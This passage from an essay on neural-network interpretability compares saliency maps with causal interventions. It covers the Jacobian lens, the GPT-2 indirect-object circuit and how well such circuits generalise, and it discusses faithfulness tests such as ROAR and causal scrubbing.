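A probe that predicts refusal from the activations belongs on the first rung, and Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the second. They do not assign a rung to the plain gradient, but it fits the second too, because it measures the effect of a small change to the input. The ladder therefore groups patching with gradients and separates both from much mechanistic work. Joshi and colleagues put sparse autoencoders on the first rung, since training one yields only a compact description of the activations. They also put automatically written labels there, since a label usually needs only to predict when a feature is active. By this standard, a gradient map from 2013 has stronger causal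 evidence behind it than a labelled feature that nobody has intervened on.

The third rung is harder to place. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further supervision, and say they need a model of what stays fixed. This seems too strict for an edit to a named activation. A researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with and without the edit, keeping everything else the same, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. Their objection is stronger when the counterfactual is about a concept. To find out whether the model would have refused a request if it had represented it as harmful, a researcher must first decide which change to the activations counts as representing it that way.

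In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming something one or two rungs above the evidence, often because a paper described a patching result with a verb such as "encodes" or referred to "the circuit". The proportion depends on how strictly one reads such verbs, which some researchers use out of habit. But these claims go beyond a sound measurement, as does a viewer who sees bright pixels on a bird in a saliency map and concludes that the network recognised its plumage.

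### The Jacobian lens

Gradients have lately moved to the centre of mechanistic work. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool for reading which words an internal activation disposes a model to produce, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is the table of all partial derivatives of one list of numbers with respect to another. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers computed how the final-layer activation $h_{\text{final}}$ at position $t'$ responds to a small change in the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier or equal position $t$, and took the average:

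$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, t' \ge t,\, \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\, t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\, t}}\right].$$

The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and passes the result through the model's final step, which turns it into a score for every word in the vocabulary. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

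Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as measuring an activation's "first-order causal effect" on the output. The term fits an averaged gradient, and it would fit a gradient saliency map equally well. They average across prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with how it uses the concept in that prompt. SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over copies of one image, so its map still describes that image, whereas the lens gives one fixed table per layer that applies to any text.

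Later variants borrow more from saliency. *R-lens* keeps the averaging but computes the backward pass with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, which had earlier fixed attribution patching in GPT-2 Large. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of such lenses, notes that the J-lens and R-lens use the same forward computation and differ only in their gradients. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, adopted the same rules for a J++ lens. They also found that some text positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average, so they group similar activations, compute a Jacobian for each group, and give little or no weight to groups that yield poor readings.

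A word that appears earlier and is easier to read does not necessarily describe the network more accurately, as the history of image saliency showed. The R-lens researchers therefore ran an ablation. On 30 two-step questions, they removed from the activations the direction that each lens assigns to the unspoken middle step, such as "Japan". On nearly all the models they tried, removing the R-lens direction turned more correct answers into wrong ones than removing the J-lens direction did. This result is a better reason to prefer the R-lens than its cleaner word lists are, although 30 questions is a small sample.

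Gurnee and colleagues tested the original lens with several kinds of intervention. In a swap, they exchanged the amounts of two lens directions in an activation, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to a question about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap ranked the expected new answer first 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also added single directions. When they added "lightning" while the model read a question about implanted thoughts, the model reported detecting lightning. In an ablation, they removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, which impaired multi-step reasoning but left most simpler abilities intact.

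The most demanding test used clamping, which holds chosen quantities at their normal values while something else changes. The researchers built a direction for each unspoken middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part that lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers clamped the lens part to stop later layers from restoring the new concept there. A false interpretation of the lens would probably have failed this test, because swapping the remainder could easily have changed more answers than swapping the lens part.

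When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 types of question, the expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words did particularly badly. Responses to the paper are mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method finds something significant inside models, while *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on the much smaller GPT-2.

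An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows most directly what a full-sized intervention can add to an averaged gradient. They gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. When they intervened to swap "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still wrote fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the passage. Only the swap revealed that the last two tasks did not depend on what the lens was reading.

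## Local and global explanation

According to premise 2, interventions describe mechanisms that hold across inputs, while a saliency map concerns only one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses this contrast to define the field. On its account, GradCAM, Integrated Gradients and SHAP help explain why a model made one particular decision, while mechanistic work aims to explain how the model solves a general class of problems. But the paper's list of local methods also includes masking, which, like occlusion, is an intervention, so even these defenders of the contrast don't class every intervention as global.

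People use "global" in three senses. An explanation may hold over many inputs, such as every sentence of a certain form. It may cover the whole computation, from the prompt to the scores for the next word. Or it may hold across models, such as a larger network or the same network after more training. An explanation can be global in one sense and local in the others. For example, a full trace of how a network processed "The capital of France is" covers the whole computation for only one input. The finding that a certain component copies any name it attends to holds over thousands of inputs but describes only one step. Premise 2 uses the first sense, but its defenders often support it with evidence about the other two.

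### How many inputs each method covers

A single heatmap covers one image, but saliency research has also examined how classifiers behave across many images. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues computed heatmaps for a collection of photographs and grouped similar ones together. Each group suggested a strategy the classifier used on many images. In one group of horse photographs, the heatmaps highlighted a corner of the picture instead of the animal, because many of the horse photographs had a source tag there. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier called it a horse. Concept relevance propagation (Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) computes a separate heatmap for each internal channel and displays it beside the images for which that channel mattered most. The Jacobian lens also has wide scope because it averages gradients.

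Causal interventions vary in scope as much as saliency explanations do. Patching the France activation into the Italy run tested one pair of prompts. An attribution graph, which traces influence between features in a replacement model, describes one prompt.

| Method | Kind | What one result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Saliency | One image |
| Clustered heatmaps | Saliency | Groups of images in a data set |
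| Concept relevance propagation | Saliency | One image, compared with others that use the same channel |
| Patch on a pair of prompts | Intervention | That pair |
| Attribution graph | Attribution, checked by interventions | One prompt |
| Circuit averaged over a template | Intervention, or a gradient estimate of one | The average over prompts of that form |
| Claim read from the weights | Neither | Every input that meets the claim's conditions |

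The distinction between local and global methods is therefore not the same as the distinction between saliency and intervention. A result has wider scope when it is based on more inputs and more varied ones, and researchers can collect many inputs for either kind of method. Premise 2 could still be true in a weaker form if the circuits that researchers find by intervention hold well beyond the prompts they used. The best-studied circuit in a language model is a good test of this.

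### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. They looked at how it completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and compared the model's scores for the two names. The model scored the right name higher than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and by 3.56 on average across all prompts.

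To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another along a chosen route. They paired each prompt with one that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

1. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on the second prompt. For three heads in the last layers, this greatly reduced the score difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers.
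2. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four. Patching these four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so their normal effect is to steer attention away from it.
3. Tracing those four heads back in the same way led to others that are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has appeared before.

The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues describe it as an algorithm that finds the names, removes any that are repeated, and outputs the one that remains. The circuit kept 87% of the model's average score difference when all other heads were ablated.

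This is a much fuller account than any heatmap provides, but it doesn't cover the whole computation. The researchers left the MLP layers untouched, and the model cannot do the task if every MLP layer after the first is removed. They also ablated heads by setting them to their average over prompts from the same template, which preserves grammatical information. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names more than how it predicts that a name should come next. When the researchers ablated all the name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

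### When both names are repeated

The three-step algorithm removes repeated names, so it should have nothing to output when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested this outside the original templates by adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day", and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead did not increase the errors. Knowing the circuit helped them find this weakness, but the algorithm does not explain why the model still chose correctly in most cases.

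In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on 200 such prompts of each type.

| Prompts | Full model's score difference | Original circuit's score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain because of how researchers test circuits. They ablate everything outside the circuit, including the routes by which the second "Mary" reaches the heads that detect repetition. Those heads receive both repeated names in the intact model, but after ablation they receive only the repeated "John", which they correctly suppress.

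Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts with the original method. They found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections when "Mary" appeared twice and 20 more when it appeared three times. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is true of the heads, but neither the three-step algorithm nor the original circuit's match with the model held on the new prompts. Someone who knew only the published explanation would have made a wrong prediction about these prompts.

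### What an average hides

Most circuit studies score each component on many prompts and average the scores. The result describes a data set, but it may not describe what happens on any particular prompt. Suppose half the prompts name Mary first and half name John first, and four components change the score difference as follows:

| Component | Mary first | John first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
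| P | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| S | +2 | 0 | +1 |

Component P has a large effect on every prompt, but its average effect is the same as that of Q, which does nothing. R and S also have equal averages, although S is active on only half the prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes the usual procedure as averaging the scores first and then keeping the components with the largest absolute values. This procedure would drop P. Taking absolute values before averaging would give P a score of 2, but a component that always adds 2 would get the same score, so only the scores for separate groups of prompts distinguish the two.

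GPT-2 small has a head that depends on name order in a similar way. On prompts that repeat both names, Nainani and colleagues found that head 2 in layer 2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, and that the model does better when that name is the right answer. The overall score difference is roughly the average of the differences when the first name is the right answer and when it isn't.

Averaging can also combine two mechanisms into one circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model must say what a given box contains after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". A circuit scores 1 if it reproduces the model's behaviour and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17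 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, about as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both, yet a researcher who did not know about the mixture could have published it as one mechanism.

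### How far circuits carry over to new wording

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. For 136 pairs of variants, they tested whether each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts about as well as that variant's own circuit did. Both circuits carried over in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The result depended heavily on the task. Both circuits carried over in all 9 pairs for completing a repeated sequence, but in only 3 of 21 pairs for indirect objects. In another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the score of a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

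Wu and colleagues found a sharper split when they traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that required GPT-2 small to make a verb agree with its subject. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none between groups. The researchers conclude that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in endlessly many ways. The result doesn't fully support this conclusion. Many templates shared each of the two circuits, so there may be far fewer circuits than phrasings. Still, a claim that the model has a single agreement circuit would have been wrong. Models trained to use few weights did not solve the problem, because their circuits overlapped more between unrelated tasks as well as between templates.

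*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, in models that rate sentences, rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of prompts did. In one case, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 75%, compared with 65–70% for two halves of the same data and under 5% for random circuits. Also renaming the prompt's field labels reduced the overlap further. Perhaps a model treats a reworded instruction as essentially the same input, while a new sentence structure moves the relevant words to other positions.

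A low overlap can also result from an error in the search method. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes an indirect-object prompt on which a standard method failed to find a small circuit that reproduced the model's answer. Circuits found on paraphrases of the prompt did reproduce it, so the method had missed a good circuit. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts, as Rai and colleagues did, therefore gives better evidence of a different mechanism than comparing the circuits' connections.

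One response is to stop looking for a single circuit per task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit for each indirect-object prompt and then look for clusters. In GPT-2 small the clusters depend mainly on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, on smaller changes of wording. The same heads often appear in more than one cluster but receive different information, so the same list of heads can carry out different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues group prompts by their attribution scores before searching for circuits. This separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had carried over, but for the other pairs it was not consistently better than random grouping. Both groups use the same remedy as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for heatmaps, which is to explain inputs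 one at a time and generalise only over those that look alike. Both also use Integrated Gradients to compute their scores.

### Other tasks, larger models and further training

The evidence for reuse is stronger at the level of components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced the indirect-object circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and answers a question such as "What color is the pencil?" When the most important 2% of heads were taken for each task, the two circuits contained 32 different heads and shared 25 of them. The main difference was that the heads which steer attention away from wrong names did not help with the colour task.

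Merullo and colleagues predicted from this finding that if those heads steered attention away from the wrong colours, the rest of the shared circuit would produce the right answer. When they adjusted four heads to do this, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads changed as the indirect-object circuit implied. A false account of the circuit would have been unlikely to predict this. But both tasks end with copying a word from the prompt, so some overlap in the copying heads is expected. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes a similar limit in its comparison of two yes-or-no tasks, where a shared circuit may reflect shared processing of the answer. It advises against assuming either reuse or failure in a new setting.

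The attention heads that perform a task can change during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one after about 30 billion. The model's performance did not drop, because other heads compensated.

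To check whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each of its three steps. The share stayed above 70% for the step that produces the answer and was generally above 50% for the other two. They found no sudden shifts during training, and the results were similar in the larger models. An explanation that names steps may therefore still hold after further training has made one that names heads out of date. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue on this basis that researchers should test which level of description gives a stable explanation instead of assuming it in advance.

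Tigges and colleagues found this stability in only one family of models, on tasks simple enough for small models, and they expect that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. The steps also differ between families. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the right name, while the corresponding heads in Pythia lower the score of the wrong one. Sun and Toneva (2026) compared the two families in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* without first describing their algorithms. They altered components outside each model's circuit to create variants that should work the same way, then tested whether the activations of one model's variants could be distinguished from those of another model. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of models within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, and pairs from different families averaged 0.13. On this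 task, a small Pythia model is therefore a reasonable guide to a large one but a poor guide to GPT-2.

### Claims read from the weights

Defenders can reply that these studies test only one way of finding mechanisms. Activations change with every prompt, but the weights stay the same for every input after training. If researchers can read a mechanism directly from the weights, they do not need to generalise from a sample of prompts.

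The clearest success is a small network that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Sharkey and colleagues cite it as a case where the network's method was one that people understood only in retrospect. The network turns numbers into angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock, and $9 + 5 = 14$ does leave 2 when divided by 12. In general, with $p$ hours on the clock, each possible answer $c$ gets a score proportional to

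$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a + b - c)}{p}\right),$$

where $k$ sets how many times the angles go round the circle. The network adds up such scores for several values of $k$, and the total is highest when $c$ is the right answer. The formula covers every pair of numbers, and because there are only $p^2$ pairs, researchers can also run the network on all of them. The hand-built curve detector is a comparable success in an image classifier, though nobody can run a classifier on every image.

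A claim read from a language model's weights is usually conditional. Suppose a unit computes $h = \max(0, u - v)$ and adds $2h$ to the output. The weights alone show that, for every input, if $u$ is greater than $v$, raising $u$ by 1 adds 2 to the output. A patch on a prompt where $u$ is far below $v$ would not reveal this. But we cannot tell from these weights how often $u$ exceeds $v$ in real text, because that depends on all the earlier layers and on what people write.

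Wang and colleagues made a claim of this kind about the name movers. They took the model's early representation of a name, multiplied it by the weights that determine what a head writes, and converted the result into word scores. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. For all three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test gives good reason to believe that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, in any sentence. It doesn't show which name they will attend to, and that varied in the studies of changed prompts. Wang and colleagues planned similar checks on the weights of the heads that detect repeated names, but ran out of time.

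Franco and colleagues apply the idea to attention. For each head, they break down the weight matrix that sets its attention into a list of directions through which earlier components can influence it. The list is the same for every prompt, but they have to run the model on a particular prompt to find out which directions matter there, and those directions differ between clusters of prompts.

So far, researchers have read complete mechanisms from the weights of small networks, and single steps of mechanisms from the weights of language models. These results support a version of premise 2, but not the version about interventions, because reading weights doesn't change anything. Saliency maps are also not always local, since the gradient map of a linear model is the same at every input.

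Claims about larger models still rest on samples of text. The AI company Goodfire argued that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, partly because short descriptions predict when they are active. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied that this depends on which documents Goodfire used, and proposed testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Ordinary documents contain few such cases, so a description that works well on them may fail on the inputs where safety researchers most need it to work.

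## What makes an explanation of a network testable

Premise 3 is that claims resting on interventions can fail a test. A claim can fail a test only if it rules out some result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. If every possible result would fit the claim, the experiment cannot count for or against it.

On its own, a heatmap with bright pixels on a bird implies only that anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same numbers. The explanation "the network recognised the bird" doesn't specify what the network would do if the bird were missing. A researcher can make this explanation testable by predicting, for example, that covering the brightest tenth of the pixels will lower the "bird" score more than covering a random tenth.

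Claims about a network's components also range from vague to precise. The claim that a head "is involved with names" is compatible with almost any measurement, whereas the claim that it "copies the name it attends to" would be false if the head attended to "John" and raised the score of "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested the copying claim on the name movers in the indirect-object circuit and found that the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. A sentence in which the head attends to the wrong name and copies it would not refute the claim.

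Another of their predictions was riskier. They suspected that the heads which detect a repeated name pass on the position of its first occurrence, not the name itself. If so, patching in these heads' output from a sentence where the name first occurs in a different position should impair performance, but patching it in from a sentence with a different name in the same position should not. The first patch did at least 88% as much damage as patching the heads that receive the signal, and the second did less than 8% as much. Either patch could have produced a result that refuted the hypothesis.

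In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) show how to strengthen a vague claim step by step, using the example of neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves.

| Strength | Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how the network works | None, because "foundation" is too vague |
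| Weak | If selectivity matters, the network will contain selective neurons | Finding none (though finding some proves little) |
| Average | If the network needs selective neurons for its accuracy, ablating them will lower it | No loss of accuracy |
| Strong | Ablating curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity; if the network instead spreads curves across many neurons, ablating a combined direction will do more damage | Damage unrelated to selectivity |

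Only the last two claims involve an intervention, which partly supports premise 3. But the average and strong claims both use ablation, and the strong one is better because it specifies which images the network will do worse on, by how much, and what to expect if a rival account is true.

### Tests for saliency maps

Leavitt and Morcos criticise saliency research for relying on pictures that look convincing. Yet the evidence they cite against saliency maps comes from tests, including the randomisation tests. They also cite two studies of whether the maps help people predict a network's answers. The maps made no difference in one study and helped only slightly in the other.

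In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two further tests, which they call causal metrics. The deletion test removes an image's pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the map, and records how the network's probability for the original class changes. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly, so the area under the probability curve should be small. The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, which gives a large area.

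The scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore use a blurred background for insertion, which raises every method's score. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours more spread-out ones, so a method can score best on one test but not on the other.

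A more basic problem is that classifiers do not normally see images with missing pixels during training, and may fail on them for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A trained classifier's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on photographs altered in this way reached about 64%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, and the original classifier had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

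Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), takes account of this:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, for example the top 30%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for other percentages, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

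If the map found the informative pixels, a new network trained without them should do badly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of computing maps on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each condition. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were worse than random selection at finding informative pixels, at every percentage of pixels removed, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random selection, but ordinary SmoothGrad did not.

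ROAR examines a different network from the one the map is meant to explain. Suppose the original network recognises a bird by its beak, and the retrained one learns to recognise it by its feet once the beak is removed. A map that marks the beak is right about the original network but gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide the effect of removing important pixels. ROAR is therefore a better test of whether the marked pixels hold information missing from the rest of the image than of whether a particular network used them.

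A map can also do well on ROAR without reflecting any network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because the test then removed whole regions, which are harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, removing a random rectangle covering half the image reduced the new network's accuracy to 28%, compared with 71% for removing the same number of scattered pixels.

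They also prove that a map that is the same for every network can score better than one that depends on the network, even with only two pixels. Suppose the label depends only on the first pixel, and a method marks the first pixel for some networks and the second for others. When the method marks the second pixel, removing it leaves the first, and a retrained network can still read the label from that. If a fixed map always marks the first pixel, removing the marked pixel always removes the label's information, so the fixed map gets a better score.

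### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Saliency maps were therefore testable, and many failed. Circuit researchers have their own tests, and Wang and colleagues defined three of them mathematically. Let $F(M)$ be the average amount by which the full model scores the right name above the wrong one, and let $F(C)$ be the same average when only the circuit $C$ is left intact. For a set of components $K$, $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without those components, and $M \setminus K$ is the full model without them.

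- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of the circuit's components.
- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of its other components for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Completeness tests whether a circuit leaves out redundant mechanisms, as in "A or B". If either of two mechanisms can produce the right answer, a circuit containing only one of them is still faithful. But removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the full model leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still has the other mechanism, so the two no longer match. Minimality rules out the opposite error, including components that aren't needed. Without it, the whole network would count as an explanation, because it is trivially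 faithful and complete.

The indirect-object circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, which gives the 87% figure. Wang and colleagues could not check completeness for every $K$, because even 26 heads give about 67 million possible sets. When they tried random sets and whole classes of heads, the circuit still matched the model. They then searched for sets that maximized the mismatch and found one with a mismatch of 3.09, nearly the full score difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete, as they reported in the paper that introduced it. For minimality, every component changed the score difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low bar.

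Faithfulness scores can also be clearly bad. Rai and colleagues used attribution patching to find indirect-object circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. On the kinds of prompt used to find them, these circuits scored between −0.85 and 0.40, on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0.

The tests for saliency maps and circuits share one basic experiment. Let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be the variables a researcher can set, $b_i$ a replacement value for $v_i$, and $S$ the set that the explanation marks as important. The researcher can keep only that set or remove only that set:

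$$f_{\text{keep}} = f(x \mid do(v_i := b_i \text{ for all } i \notin S)), \qquad f_{\text{remove}} = f(x \mid do(v_i := b_i \text{ for all } i \in S)).$$

If the variables are pixels, $f_{\text{keep}}$ is one point on the insertion curve and $f_{\text{remove}}$ is one point on the deletion curve. If they are attention heads, $f_{\text{keep}}$ is the output that researchers use to measure faithfulness, and $f_{\text{remove}}$ is the output after they ablate the circuit. The procedures differ in other ways:

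| | Deletion and insertion | ROAR | Circuit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation tested | A ranking of pixels for each image | A ranking of pixels for each image | One set of components for all prompts |
| Network tested | The original | A new one trained on altered images | The original |
| Good result | The probability falls or rises quickly | The new network does badly | The circuit's output matches the full model's |
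| Test for a missed mechanism | None | None | Completeness |

The last two rows favour circuit research. An insertion score improves whenever the class probability rises faster, even if it rises above the network's probability for the intact image, but a circuit that outperforms the full model has a faithfulness gap. Completeness is a demanding test with no equivalent in deletion and insertion. A researcher could still apply it to a saliency map by removing some of the marked pixels from both the full image and the version that keeps only the marked ones, then comparing the outputs. Circuit researchers have developed better tests, but those tests do not depend on the variables being inside the network.

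### How the ablation affects the score

Circuit researchers, like saliency researchers, must choose what replaces the parts they remove. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. It then varied the choices one at a time on the indirect-object circuit, whose published score was 87%.

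- Removing the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, gave substantially higher scores. When they also kept to the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well above 100%, even though this version corresponds best to the published hypothesis.
- Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of an average over prompts, gave lower scores.
- Ablating heads at every word position, including the positions where the circuit uses them, also gave lower scores.
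- Using more prompts to calculate the average activation gave higher scores.

The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing by the model's result. Suppose the full model's score difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. But the circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that recovery varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of per cent, which is possible when the model's own difference is close to zero. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts.

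Some of these choices also change what the experiment tests. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network whose weights come from a known program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of the network's connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero removes the position, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, but the first applies to a circuit that is given the positions, and the second to a circuit that must supply them itself.

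A claim that a circuit "performs the task" is incomplete until the researcher specifies the ablation. For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to find the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to find the one that determines which name it outputs. Specifying the ablation makes the claim narrower and easier to refute.

### Stricter tests

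Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposes testing an explanation in every way its wording allows. The researcher first writes the explanation as a simple algorithm and specifies which part of the network carries out each step. Software then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

Take a network that receives three numbers and must report whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their results, and C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), this hypothesis allows the following replacements:

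- A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
- C's activation can come from any input.
- The second and third numbers that reach A can also come from any input, because A supposedly uses only the first.

The software makes all the permitted replacements at once, at random, over many runs. If performance falls, something in the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a researcher believes that A checks whether the first number is greater than 5. Under that hypothesis, 4 and 1 are equivalent, so on the input (4, 0, 7) the software may give A the activation from an input that begins with 1. When it does, the answer changes from yes to no, which exposes the mistake.

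Under this procedure, a more detailed explanation permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail, while a vague one passes easily. Redwood Research recommends starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while checking whether performance holds. Its researchers did this for induction heads in a two-layer model, and tested their earlier explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets balance.

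The method tests only which inputs an explanation treats as equivalent, so it can't distinguish "A is active when the number is greater than 3" from "A is active when the number is not greater than 3". Redwood Research acknowledges that some incorrect hypotheses will pass. The full procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it treats every path through the network separately and, as Miller and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

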